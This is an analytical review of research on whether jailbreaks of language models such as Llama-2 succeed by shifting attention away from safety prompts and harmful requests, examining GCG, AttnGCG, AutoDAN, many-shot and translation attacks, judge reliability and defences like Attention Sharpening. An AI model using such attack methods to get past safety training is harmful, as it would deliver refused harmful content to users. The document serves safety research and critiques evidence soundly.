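# Attention to Safety Prompts and Introspection in Jailbroken Language Models

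## Attention weights, safety prompts and jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input that makes a safety-trained language model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Jailbreaks include role-play scenarios, translation into languages with little training data, and strings of characters selected by a search algorithm. Since 2024, several research groups have tried to explain jailbreaks through attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier text when it produces the next word. They report that when a jailbreak succeeds, the model gives less attention to the safety-related parts of its input. Some also argue that this reduced attention is why the jailbreak succeeds.

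The input to an attacked model begins with the system prompt, which is text the deployer places before the conversation. The safety prompt is the part of the system prompt that tells the model to refuse harmful requests. The user's message contains the harmful request, which the model should refuse, and the adversarial context, which is the text the jailbreak adds around that request.

The claim about attention has two versions, which differ in which part of the input receives less attention. Hu, Chen and Ho (2025) argue in *Attention Slipping* that the model attends less and less to the harmful request as the attack proceeds, "ultimately causing a jailbreak". Srivastava and Panda (2026) argue in *Attention Is Where You Attack* that the safety instructions in the system prompt become "effectively invisible" if the model attends elsewhere while it writes. Both versions are claims about cause,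 but measuring attention alone can only show a correlation.

### Tokens, heads and the softmax formula

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which work in parallel to copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. Even small models have many heads. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) count 1,024 in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers of 32 heads, and 16,128 in the largest model of the same family.

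When a head updates a given token, it first computes a raw score $z_j$ for that token and for every token before it. The score measures the match between a "query" vector from the token that is reading and a "key" vector from token $j$. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_t e^{z_t}}$$

The weights are all positive and sum to 1. Finally, the head takes a third vector from each token, multiplies it by that token's weight, and adds up the results. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the output as $\sum_j \alpha_j f(x_j)$, where $f(x_j)$ is the vector from token $j$. A token's contribution therefore depends on both its weight and its vector.

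The attention share of a stretch of text is the sum of the weights $\alpha_j$ over its tokens, for one head and one reading token. It lies between 0 and 1. Researchers choose different reading tokens. Hu and colleagues measure the share when the model generates its first output token, while Srivastava and Panda average it over all output tokens. Any single figure for "the model's attention" also summarises hundreds of heads, or a selection of them.

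### Dilution

Because the weights sum to 1, tokens compete for attention, and it is easy to work out what happens when somebody lengthens the input. Let $Z_{orig}$ be the sum of $e^{z}$ over the tokens already there and $Z_{added}$ the same sum over the new ones. A token that had the weight $e^{z_j}/Z_{orig}$ now has $e^{z_j}/(Z_{orig}+Z_{added})$. Adding this up over the whole stretch of text gives

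$$\text{new share} = \text{old share} \times \frac{Z_{orig}}{Z_{orig}+Z_{added}}$$

The fraction is always below 1, so any added token, whatever it means, lowers the existing text's share of attention. This effect is called dilution. Srivastava and Panda prove the formula as a lemma about jailbreaks, but it isn't specific to safety. *Look Closer, Look Back, or Wait for Agentic Streaming Video Understanding* (2026) derives the same effect for video, where old frames reduce attention to recent ones.

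If a head gives equal weight to each of forty input tokens, and twenty of them are the safety prompt, the safety prompt's share of attention is 0.5. Adding sixty tokens with the same score multiplies that share by 40/(40+60), or 0.4, which reduces it to 0.2. If each added token instead has twice the weight of an old one (a raw score only about 0.69 higher), $Z_{added}$ is 120, the factor is 40/160, and the share falls to 0.125, a loss of three quarters. The calculation assumes no change in how the model processes safety, and sixty tokens of a bread recipe would have the same effect if they had the same scores.

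Measurements on real models partly follow this pattern. *LaPA²* (2025), a study of controllable text generation, shows that when attention scores are similar on average, the expected share of attention on a fixed opening passage equals the passage's length divided by the total length. A curve of this form closely fitted the measured attention. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) likewise describes the decline in attention as a geometric consequence of a growing context.

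*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) tracked the system prompt's share of attention in Llama-2 7B over several turns of dialogue and found that it fell even though nobody attacked the model. The share hardly changed within a turn but dropped from one turn to the next. The dialogue's growing length alone does not explain this pattern, because uniform dilution would make the share decline smoothly, regardless of turns.

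The formula also simplifies by holding the old scores fixed. Above the first layer, a token that comes after the adversarial context carries information from it, which changes the token's queries and may raise or lower its attention scores for the safety prompt. A measured drop in share therefore combines dilution with changed scores. Comparing a jailbreak with the bare harmful request cannot separate the two effects, because the bare request is shorter. Adding harmless text of the same length would make the comparison fairer, though it would match only the number of added tokens, not their scores.

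Dilution can still be harmful. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) gives dilution as the reason for failures to find documents in very long inputs. But *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) points out that dilution "does not necessarily affect the output of the layer", because a layer can filter out what the irrelevant tokens contribute and rescale the rest. Whether a smaller share of attention matters has to be tested case by case.

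### Attention sinks

Some tokens receive a great deal of attention whatever their content. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) named these tokens attention sinks. The sink is usually the first token. In inputs of 4,096 tokens, the last token often gave more than half of its attention to the first in all but the bottom two layers. Barbero and colleagues found that the first token received almost 80% of attention for a typical prompt in Llama 3.1 405B. The first token's average weight was at least 0.8 in 78% of that model's heads and in 46% of the 8B model's heads.

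The first few tokens attract so much attention partly because of their position. A token can't attend to tokens that come after it, so the first few are the only ones that every later token can attend to. *FocuSFT* (2026) describes them as a place for surplus attention when nothing else is relevant. This surplus has little effect because the first token's value vector, which is what a head copies, is much smaller than those of other tokens, according to *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024). Barbero and colleagues examined one head in Google's Gemma 7B that responds sharply to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token, which has almost no effect.

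The attention sink complicates measurements of attention to a system prompt. The system prompt comes at the start of the input, so the tokens researchers count usually include the sink. Srivastava and Panda number the system-prompt positions from 1, so their score includes any sink at that position.

Counting the sink as part of the system prompt can greatly inflate the measured loss of attention. In the earlier example of forty equal tokens, twenty of which are safety tokens, adding a sink with 160 times the weight of an ordinary token leaves the safety tokens with 0.1 of the attention. If the sink is counted as part of the system prompt, the prompt's share is 0.9. When sixty more ordinary tokens are added, the safety tokens' share falls from 0.1 to about 0.08, while the share that includes the sink falls from 0.9 to 0.69. A researcher using the second measure would report that the system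 prompt had lost a fifth of the head's attention, but almost nine tenths of that loss would come from the sink, which contributes next to nothing.

### Attention and influence

Studies of jailbreaks tend to conflate three different quantities: attention to the safety prompt, attention to the harmful request, and the influence of either text on the output. The safety prompt and the request share a fixed total of attention in each head, so more attention to one may mean less to the other, although a long adversarial context will reduce both. A result about attention to the request does not confirm a result about attention to the safety prompt, and neither share measures influence on the output.

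In Kobayashi and colleagues' formula, each attention weight multiplies a vector, so a token's contribution to the output depends on the vector's length as well as the weight. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) gives an example in which a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 adds twice as much to the output as a weight of 1.0 on a vector of length 1. Kobayashi and colleagues found that in BERT, an older language model, the tokens that mark boundaries between passages received very large weights but contributed little because their vectors were short.

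Another reason is that information from the safety prompt can reach the last token indirectly. A token in the middle of the input can pick up the information in an early layer, and the last token can get it from that token in a later layer without attending to the safety prompt.

Researchers have long disagreed about how far attention weights can explain what a model does. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that the weights were frequently uncorrelated with other measures of a word's importance, and that very different weights could yield the same prediction. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019) found slightly more support for attention weights: the highest weight often had more impact than a lower one, but in many cases it had hardly any. The best-known reply to Jain and Wallace, "Attention is not not Explanation", objected that the substitute weights did not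 perform as reliably as the learned ones, as *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) recounts.

That exchange predates current chat models, for which there is less evidence. *RIFT* (2026) notes that researchers have rarely compared attention-based scores with causal effects in these models, and that the few checks, on a method that combines attention across layers, found moderate to weak agreement. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) found that the words that swayed an answer received 1.7 to 4.1 times the average attention across five benchmarks. But suppressing the words with the most attention worked poorly, and finding the ones that distorted a prediction required leaving words out one at a time. Attention share is therefore a sensible way to choose which words to test first for influence, but it is weak evidence that they have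 any.

A few jailbreak studies do measure influence. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) gives each attention head in Llama-2 a "safety influence score" and reports that the eight highest-scoring heads have a lower combined score on jailbreak prompts than on plain harmful requests. In one class of attack, a single head's score rose even though the combined score fell. These results are compatible with the attention claim but do not replicate it, because they concern a head's effect on the reply, which can change while its attention stays the same.

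### What a correlation leaves open

Even if the safety prompt receives a smaller share of attention in successful jailbreaks than in failed ones, after accounting for length and attention sinks, there are at least three possible explanations.

Reduced attention to the safety prompt may cause the model to comply, because the heads that would have carried the instruction to refuse carry other information instead. It may also be a by-product of compliance. A model that is already on its way to complying for some unrelated reason needs the details of the task more than its instructions, so it attends more to those details. Or the adversarial context may produce both effects separately. For example, a longer role-play scenario could be more persuasive and also dilute the safety prompt more, so that attention and compliance would be correlated even though neither affected the other.

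An experiment could help distinguish these explanations by restoring attention to the safety prompt while leaving the jailbreak in place. Refusals should return if lost attention is the cause (in statistical terms, if it mediates the jailbreak's effect), but little should change if it is a by-product or if lost attention and the loss of refusals share a cause. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* describes its result as "merely the co-occurrence" of lost attention and drift away from instructions, and treats the causal link as a hypothesis.

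### Refusal training and the judging of attacks

A model can refuse without a safety prompt. After training a model on text, developers train it further on judgements about which replies are better. People, or another model applying written principles, make these judgements, favouring refusals to harmful requests and helpful answers to the rest. This leaves a tendency to refuse in the model's parameters, which other researchers have tied to a "refusal direction" in its activations. A jailbreak has to get past this tendency even when the model gives the safety prompt very little attention.

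The attack success rate is the fraction of harmful requests for which a judge counts the jailbreak as successful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues stress in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that the judge is an imperfect stand-in for the criterion researchers care about. The simplest judge checks the reply for phrases on a list. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026), for example, counts a reply as a success if it has at least ten characters, is not an error message, and contains none of thirty refusal phrases. The alternative is to have another language model read the request and the reply.

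Keyword matching does badly against human labels. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, had three experts label 300 replies:

| Judge | Agreement with experts | Non-jailbreaks counted as jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 56.0% | 64.2% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 90.7% | 11.6% |

Model judges make mistakes too. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges on 400 labelled replies, and even the best one counted 5.8% of the failed jailbreaks as successes.

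Keyword matching can count a jailbreak as successful when the reply avoids every refusal phrase but still doesn't answer the request. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that translate the request into a language with little training data. Keyword matching put the attacks' success rate at 96.0%, while a model judge put it at 2.7%. When the researchers read fifty of the replies from one model, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) calls such cases "empty jailbreaks" and tells graders to ask whether a reply is of any use.

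The figures above show that keyword matching can inflate the attack success rate, contrary to Srivastava and Panda, who used the method and write that it may over-count refusals but "cannot inflate" the rate. Inflation is a particular danger in experiments that tamper with a model's internals, because a damaged model may produce nonsense, which contains none of the apologies that keyword matching looks for. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that after some of Llama's internal features were pushed to extreme values, keyword matching counted nonsensical replies as jailbreaks, and a dedicated safety classifier often did too.

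The number of attempts also affects whether a harmful request succeeds. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 fifty harmful requests without a jailbreak, and none succeeded under any of their three judges. They then sampled a hundred replies to each request, and the model judge found at least one success for half of the requests, though some of the replies were incoherent. A model computes its attention for the first output token from the prompt alone, so the attention share at that point was identical in all hundred runs of a request and cannot explain why some replies passed and others were refusals.

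## System-prompt attention and attack success in Llama-2 (2024)

*AttnGCG*, by Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025), is the source of the claim that jailbreak attacks "tend to be less effective when models pay more attention to system prompts" designed for safety. The claim appears in the same words in the abstracts of the October 2024 preprint and the version published in Transactions on Machine Learning Research in 2025.

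The attack studied is GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), introduced in 2023. A search algorithm appends a string of tokens to a harmful request and revises the string over several hundred steps. The result usually looks like gibberish. Because the request stays the same while the string changes, researchers can track the model's attention and the attack's success over the course of one attack. AttnGCG is a version of GCG in which the search is also designed to shift the model's attention.

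### Average attention in the last layer

Wang and colleagues studied attacks on Llama-2-Chat-7B, a chat model that Meta released in 2023. They measured only the last layer's attention weights from the reply's tokens to the system prompt, the harmful request and the added string. They averaged the weights over the tokens in each of these parts and tracked the three averages through the steps of the attack.

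The share of attention a stretch of text receives is its average weight per token multiplied by its number of tokens. A system prompt of 100 tokens with an average weight of 0.002 and a request of 10 tokens with an average weight of 0.02 both have a share of 0.2, though the request's average is ten times higher. The average works for comparing one stretch with itself at different steps, as long as its length stays the same, but it is a poor guide to which stretch gets more attention overall.

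The scale of the published scores is also puzzling. A request on its own scores 0.0771, but the request in the paper's worked example is fourteen words long, and fourteen weights averaging 0.0771 would add up to 1.08, more than a head's total of 1. Either most requests were shorter than the example or the scores include a scaling factor, so comparing the scores with one another is safer than reading them as fractions of attention.

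The choice of the last layer matters more, because by then the added string's tokens may already carry much of the request's content. The successful jailbreaks suggest that something like this happens. GPT-4 judged the replies and counted a success only if the reply carried out the request, so the model must have used the request even when its last layer attended to it less. Hu and colleagues later measured attention to the request across all layers and heads.

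### Attention scores and success rates

The published scores are for the harmful request and appear in two tables with different baselines. One table covers GCG and AttnGCG and uses step 0 of the search as its baseline, when the added string is still meaningless filler. The other uses the request alone as its baseline and covers the in-context attack, which puts an example of earlier compliance before the request, and AutoDAN, which surrounds the request with readable text refined by a genetic algorithm.

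Neither caption for the attention-score tables names a model. A third table gives the success rates for Llama-2-Chat-7B, and Wang and colleagues compare all three tables directly, so the attention scores presumably come from the same model.

| Input | Attention score of the request | Success, GPT-4 judge | Success, keyword matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 0.0771 | 0% | 0% |
| Request with filler (step 0) | 0.0584 | not given | not given |
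| In-context attack | 0.0536 | 0% | 0% |
| GCG | 0.0456 | 48% | 51% |
| AttnGCG | 0.0417 | 58% | 60% |
| AutoDAN | 0.0119 | 35% | 56% |

Attention to the system prompt can fall without a successful jailbreak. The in-context attack lowered the attention score by 30% compared with the request alone, but it never succeeded. Filler alone lowered the score by 24%, and in the paper's example the model still refused. This second drop looks like dilution rather than persuasion, since the filler is meaningless.

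The filler is still the better baseline for GCG, because the search starts from it and revises it in place. Attention to the request fell by 22% from that baseline, and the length of the added string can't explain the drop. Measured from the bare request, the drop would be 41%, but if the two tables cover the same requests, more than half of it was already present at step 0. So GCG changed where the model attended, but by much less than a comparison with the bare request would suggest.

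Attack success also doesn't follow the order of the attention scores. The request received less than a third as much attention under AutoDAN as under AttnGCG, yet AutoDAN had far fewer successes when GPT-4 was the judge. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that a model may produce irrelevant content when its attention to the request gets too low. On their account, lower attention makes the model more likely to agree, but not more likely to give an answer that fits the request.

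Comparing the two judges gives a rough check on this explanation. Keyword matching counts an off-topic reply as a success, while GPT-4 should not. As the explanation predicts, the judges differ most on AutoDAN, by 21 percentage points, compared with 3 for GCG and 2 for AttnGCG. But if lower attention made agreement more likely, AutoDAN should have had the highest success rate under keyword matching. Its rate was 56%, below AttnGCG's 60%.

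The explanation also makes the original claim harder to test. If success rises as attention falls and then drops again below some unknown point, almost any set of four attacks will fit. The researchers would need to specify that point beforehand. They also ran AttnGCG on prompts that AutoDAN had already produced, which brought success to 91%, and they suggest that AutoDAN's very low attention score provided a good starting point. They therefore use the same low score to explain both AutoDAN's weak result alone and the strong result of the combination. Scores for the combined prompts could show whether attention to the request had recovered, but the two attention tables cover only the separate attacks.

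A simpler explanation for AutoDAN's low score may be that its prompt repeats the request, four times in the paper's example. A model that reads all four copies divides its attention among them, so the average attention per token falls whether the researchers count one copy or all of them. The model could still be attending to the request as much in total as it would to a single copy.

Wang and colleagues present the comparison between AutoDAN and the in-context attack as support for their view, because the attack with the lower attention score had the higher success rate (35% against 0%). But any two attacks that differ in both attention score and success rate will show either a positive or a negative relationship between the two measures, so this comparison adds little evidence.

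A jailbreak can also succeed while the request keeps most of the attention. Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, applied a similar score to every layer of five models, including Llama-2-7B. They ran GCG with the added string either after the request, as usual, or before it. On Llama-2-7B, the attack succeeded for 40 of 100 requests with the string at the end and 35 with it at the start, as judged by GPT-4. When the string came last, the later layers attended more to it than to the request, which agrees with the earlier finding. But when it came first, the request received most of the attention at most layers, even in successful jailbreaks.

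Eddoubi and colleagues found that early layers attended more to a string placed at the start, which partly supports the idea that successful strings attract attention. They conclude that the link between attention and success is "incomplete" when researchers look only at middle and later layers. A last-layer score partly measures where the attacker put the added text. This also makes the in-context attack hard to compare with GCG, because the in-context attack puts its text before the request and GCG puts it after.

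### From the request to the safety prompt

None of these numbers is about the safety prompt. The only evidence for the claim in the abstract is one figure, which plots attention to the system prompt, the request and the added string over the steps of the attack. Wang and colleagues observe that attention to the request and attention to the safety prompt rise and fall together. They write that they "believe" heavy attention to a harmful request leads to heavy attention to the safety instructions, which then causes a refusal.

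A fall in attention to both the request and the system prompt is weak evidence for that chain of causes, because the added string can draw attention away from both without one fall causing the other. The system prompt's average attention may also include an attention sink.

The settings raise a more basic problem. In their main evaluation, the researchers tested seven models:

- Llama-2-Chat at two sizes, and Llama-3-8B
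- Gemma at two sizes
- Mistral-7B and the larger Mixtral-8x7B

Only Mistral-7B had a safety prompt, while the other six models ran with no system prompt. Wang and colleagues say they removed Llama 2's system prompt to keep the comparison within the Llama family fair, because Meta released Llama 3 without specifying one.

Those six models had no safety prompt, so they could not lose attention to one, and the attacks had only refusal training to overcome. It is also unclear how this setting fits with the figure for Llama-2-Chat-7B. Either the system-prompt curve comes from a run with different settings, or it covers something else at the start of the input, such as the markers that open the conversation. The second possibility would weaken the claim, because those markers contain no safety instructions and the first of them probably acts as an attention sink.

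The researchers repeated the attacks on the three Llama models with Meta's standard Llama 2 system prompt, which asks for safe and harmless answers. GCG succeeded on Llama-2-Chat-7B for 46% of requests with this prompt and 48% without it. These rates aren't directly comparable, because the attack ran for twice as many steps with the prompt, and the researchers report that the prompt made the models harder to break. With enough steps, though, the prompt protected the model very little. If its presence makes so little difference, a loss of attention to it can't explain most of the successes.

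### Two quantities that change over the same steps

Even if the curves do show attention to a real safety prompt, they would provide little evidence about cause, because attention and success both change with the number of search steps. The search is designed to make the attack work, so the success rate rises as it runs. Attention to the system prompt may drift over the same steps for unrelated reasons, for example because the revised string happens to contain tokens with high attention scores. The two would then correlate strongly even if neither affected the other.

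A simple model shows how strong the correlation can get. Let attention to the safety prompt at step $t$ be $A_t = a - bt + \varepsilon_t$ and the success rate be $S_t = c + dt + \eta_t$, where $b$ and $d$ are positive and the noise terms $\varepsilon_t$ and $\eta_t$ are independent. Attention drifts down and success drifts up, and neither affects the other. If the trend accounts for a fraction $R_A$ of the variance in attention and a fraction $R_S$ of the variance in success, then

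$$\text{corr}(A, S) = -\sqrt{R_A R_S}$$

When the trend accounts for 90% of the variance in both attention and attack success, their correlation is −0.9. A plot of the two would show success rising steadily as attention fell, as it would if one caused the other.

Statisticians have known about this problem since at least 1926, when Udny Yule compared the proportion of marriages held in the Church of England with the death rate in England and Wales from 1866 to 1911. *On spurious regressions with trending variables* (2016) recounts that the correlation was about 0.95, although nobody thinks church weddings caused the deaths.

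The two quantities could correlate even without a steady trend. In a random walk, each value equals the previous one plus a random change. Two independent random walks often correlate strongly by chance, so according to *Exact and asymptotic distribution theory for the empirical correlation* (2023), their correlation can't be used to tell whether they are independent. More flexible statistics don't solve the problem. *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (2026) describes simulations of 1,000 pairs of independent 500-step walks, in which a measure designed to detect any form of dependence still gave substantial values.

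An attack like GCG produces each string by revising an earlier one, so the attention score at one step will usually be close to the score at the step before. Hundreds of points on one attack's curve therefore contain far less independent information than hundreds of separate attacks would.

Comparing attacks at the same step would remove the shared trend. If attacks that have run for equally long succeed more often when the safety prompt gets less attention, the number of steps can't be the reason. Wang and colleagues come close to this comparison for a single request. After 60 steps of GCG, the model attended heavily to the request and refused it, while after 60 steps of AttnGCG, it attended to the request less and complied. But this is one example, and it shows attention to the request rather than to the safety prompt. The two attack strings also differ in other ways, so the example can't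 show that attention made the difference.

### Pushing attention further

Wang and colleagues call the shift of attention "the key reason for a successful jailbreak". Their main evidence is that AttnGCG, which pushes attention further in the same direction, raised mean attack success from 64.3% to 70.6% over the seven models. This is better evidence than the curves because it comes from an intervention, but it still supports the causal claim only weakly.

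The researchers changed attention only indirectly, by changing how the search chooses its string. A different string changes far more inside the model than its attention. It may contain more persuasive tokens, or suppress the trained tendency to refuse in some other way, while attention shifts as a side effect. The measured shift was also small, with the request's attention score 8.6% lower under AttnGCG than under GCG.

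Extra guidance may also help a search whatever the guidance points towards, for example by keeping the search from getting stuck on poor strings. Comparing against a search with equally strong guidance towards something unrelated to safety would help test this. Tuning could also explain part of the gain, because the researchers used different strengths of guidance for different models, and plain GCG has no such setting.

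The results with the standard system prompt are evidence against the idea that AttnGCG works by drawing attention away from safety instructions. If it did, it should help more when those instructions are present. With the prompt, AttnGCG improved on GCG by 11 percentage points for Llama-2-Chat-7B and by 2 for the 13B model, a mean of 6.5. Without it, the mean gain was about 7. The comparison is rough because the numbers of steps again differed, but there is no sign that the safety prompt made the method more effective.

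The gain is also small compared with the range of published success rates for GCG itself. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) collects rates on Llama-2-7B from 23.7% to 88% and attributes the spread largely to chance in the search. Some of the spread must come from differences in set-up, which a comparison within one paper avoids. Even so, other researchers ought to reproduce the mean gain of 6.3 points before anyone builds a theory on it. When Jeong, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran both attacks for *SlotGCG*, AttnGCG did worse than plain GCG on both Llama-2 models and about as well on Llama 3.1 8B.

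## Attention to the harmful request in four open models (2025)

AttnGCG's attention scores came from the last layer of one model. In *Attention Slipping*, a preprint from July 2025, Hu and colleagues measured attention in every head of every layer in four newer models. Attention to the harmful request fell during jailbreaks in all four, an effect they named attention slipping. They did not measure attention to a safety prompt.

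The models were Gemma2-9B from Google, Llama3.1-8B from Meta, Qwen2.5-7B from Alibaba and Mistral-7B from Mistral AI. The harmful requests were 100 instructions from AdvBench, a dataset released with the GCG attack. The attention measurements covered three classes of attack: GCG, AutoDAN and many-shot jailbreaking, which puts invented dialogues with a compliant assistant before the request.

### The attention rate

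For each head, Hu and colleagues calculated the request's attention share at the first output token, once with the adversarial context and once without it. The attention rate is the ratio of the two:

$$\text{attention rate} = \frac{\text{request's share with the adversarial context}}{\text{request's share without it}}$$

A rate of 1 means the head gives the request the same share of attention as before the attack, and a rate of 0.3 means that share has fallen by 70%.

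If the raw scores of the existing tokens stay the same, the attention rate equals the dilution factor, $Z_{orig}/(Z_{orig}+Z_{added})$. A low rate alone therefore doesn't show that the model's handling of harm has changed. A change in the rate is more informative when the length of the added text stays the same.

Another way to deal with dilution is to compare the request with another fixed part of the prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) studied Qwen3-14B, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and divided its attention to the harmful request by its attention to a harmless part of the same prompt. New tokens dilute both parts by the same factor, which cancels out of the ratio. The ratio still fell as the reasoning grew longer, so dilution can't be the whole explanation in that setting.

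The attention rate also does not show how much attention a head originally gave the request. The rate is 0.3 both for a head whose share falls from 0.5 to 0.15 and for one whose share falls from 0.001 to 0.0003. Many heads give most of their attention to the first token and little to the request, but a median over all heads counts them as much as the heads that attend closely to the request. If only a few heads matter for refusal, their attention to the request could hold steady while the median falls.

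### Attention during GCG attacks

On Gemma2-9B, the median attention rate fell from about 0.8 at the start of the GCG search to about 0.3 at the end. Hu and colleagues report a marked drop on the other three models too. They kept GCG's added string at 60 tokens throughout the search, so the number of tokens can't explain the drop.

However, higher attention scores on the added string could explain the drop in the rate. By the dilution formula, $Z_{added}$ is a quarter of $Z_{orig}$ at a rate of 0.8 and 2.3 times $Z_{orig}$ at a rate of 0.3. If the original tokens' scores stayed the same, $Z_{added}$ must have grown about ninefold in a head at the median, which takes a rise of only 2.2 in the raw score of each added token. The search may have found tokens that attract attention without changing how well the request matched the head's query. Publishing the request's raw scores alongside the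 rates would show whether that match changed.

The drop in attention was also far more consistent than the attacks' success. In a later experiment with nearly the same settings, Hu and colleagues report that GCG succeeded for 63% of requests on undefended Qwen2.5-7B but only 11% on undefended Llama3.1-8B. Attention to the request fell on Llama3.1-8B too, so a fall alone is not enough for a jailbreak. A larger fall might be enough, but testing that would require comparing the requests for which the attack worked with those for which it failed. Llama3.1-8B would suit this comparison because all its attacks ran for the same number of steps with strings of the same length, so the shared trend that undermines AttnGCG's curves would cancel out. Hu and colleagues plot the rates of all heads together without separating successful attacks from failed ones.

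Two other studies did compare successes with failures, with different results. In *DETAM*, Li, Jiang and Wei (2025) calculated how much more attention each head gave to a token of the request than to a token of the adversarial context. In many heads, this difference was larger when the model refused a jailbreak than when it complied. As a check, they compared two groups of successful jailbreaks and concluded that chance did not explain the original result. However, if the refusals came mainly from one class of attack and the successes from another, differences in prompt layout may explain the result.

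Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026), in *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, found a much weaker link between attention and attack success. They gave Qwen3-14B 2,397 harmful prompts, half in prose and half rewritten as poems. The rewriting raised the attack success rate from 10.4% to 46.9%. They described the model's attention during the first 50 output tokens with 72 numbers, some of which measured attention to harmful words. A classifier trained on these numbers could tell poems from prose almost perfectly. Within either format, it did better than chance at predicting which prompts would succeed, but was far less accurate than at telling poems from prose.

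This is evidence against a simple rule that less attention to harm means a jailbreak, but it doesn't directly test attention slipping. The poems replace the request instead of surrounding it, often using metaphors for the harmful words, so there is no unchanged text to calculate an attention rate for. Sorokoletova and colleagues also kept only the highest weight among the 40 heads at each position, so their measure would miss a fall in most of the other heads.

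### The masking experiment

GCG's search produces a series of prompts that starts with failures and often ends with a success. AutoDAN and many-shot jailbreaking don't produce such a clear series, so Hu and colleagues worked backwards from finished jailbreaks, a procedure they call "pseudo reverse jailbreaking". They left the request unchanged and replaced a random part of the adversarial context with placeholder tokens, at levels of 100%, 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 0%. The resulting prompts range from the request surrounded by placeholders to the complete jailbreak.

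As Hu and colleagues restored more of the adversarial context, the attack success rate rose and the attention rate fell. This happened for all three classes of attack, so they conclude that attention slipping is not specific to GCG.

The design has the advantage of keeping the prompt roughly the same length at every level. But a repeated placeholder probably attracts much less attention than real words. If so, restoring the words would shift attention from the request to the added text, whether or not the words had anything to do with jailbreaking.

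Masking also disrupts the adversarial context's other effects. A role-play scenario with half its words missing is hard to follow, and an invented dialogue full of placeholders no longer shows an assistant complying. Any theory of how jailbreaks work would therefore predict less success with more masking. The close match between the two curves adds little evidence, because both move steadily and there are only five masking levels.

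As a control, researchers could place the same requests inside an ordinary, harmless story of the same length, mask the story, and restore it in the same five steps. If the attention rate fell just as far while the model kept refusing, the drop in the original experiment would reflect the difference between words and placeholders. A much smaller drop would mean that jailbreak text has some special effect on attention.

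The attention rate is also harder to interpret for many-shot jailbreaking, because the adversarial context contains harmful requests of its own. Hu and colleagues used eight invented dialogues per prompt, each with its own harmful question. The rate covers only the final request, so a lower rate doesn't show that the model attends less to harmful material overall.

### Two existing defences

Hu and colleagues next tested whether defences designed without attention in mind also restore attention to the request. Token Highlighter, from the same group, looks for the tokens that contribute most to a jailbreak and shrinks the vectors that represent them. SmoothLLM makes several copies of the user's message, randomly changes characters in each, and combines the model's replies. They ran both defences at several strengths against GCG.

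Stronger settings lowered the attack success rate on all four models and moved the attention rates back up. This would be expected if the causal claim is true, but also if the defences work by damaging the added string, since they change the text, as masking does. A scrambled string no longer has the tokens that the search selected, so it loses both its effect on attention and its ability to jailbreak the model.

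### Attention Sharpening

Attention Sharpening is the defence that Hu and colleagues built on their findings, and it comes closer to a causal test because it leaves the prompt alone. It divides the raw scores of the input tokens by a temperature $T$ below 1 before the softmax. If $A$ is the total attention that a head would normally give to the input, the new weight of input token $i$ is

$$\alpha_i' = A\,\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

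The total attention on the input stays the same, but the tokens with the highest weights get a larger share of it. The ratio between any two weights is raised to the power $1/T$, so a token with twice the weight of another ends up with 5.7 times the other's weight at a temperature of 0.4, and 32 times at 0.2.

The formula doesn't account for harm or the request's location, so it doesn't necessarily restore attention to the request. Suppose a head divides its attention between one request token, with a weight of 0.6, and one token of adversarial context, with a weight of 0.4. At a temperature of 0.4, the request's weight rises to 0.73. If the starting weights are reversed, the request's weight falls from 0.4 to 0.27.

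Attention sinks make the problem worse. If a head gives 0.8 of its attention to the first token, 0.1 to the request and 0.1 to the adversarial context, the same temperature cuts the request's share to about 0.005. The defence increases attention to the request only in heads where the request already receives the most. If attention to the request has fallen as far as Hu and colleagues report, there may be few such heads.

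Hu and colleagues plot attention rates for Token Highlighter and SmoothLLM, but for their own defence, Attention Sharpening, they plot only the attack success rate and the quality of the replies. It is therefore unknown whether Attention Sharpening raises attention to the request in their experiments, though measuring the attention rate with the defence switched on would be an easy way to check.

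To test the defence, the researchers collected successful jailbreak prompts from GCG, AutoDAN, many-shot jailbreaking and PAIR, an attack in which a second language model rewrites the request. They chose a temperature for each model and tuned the other two defences to get as close as possible to the same attack success rate.

| Model | Success, no defence | Attention Sharpening | Token Highlighter | SmoothLLM |
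|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Gemma2-9B | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Mean | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

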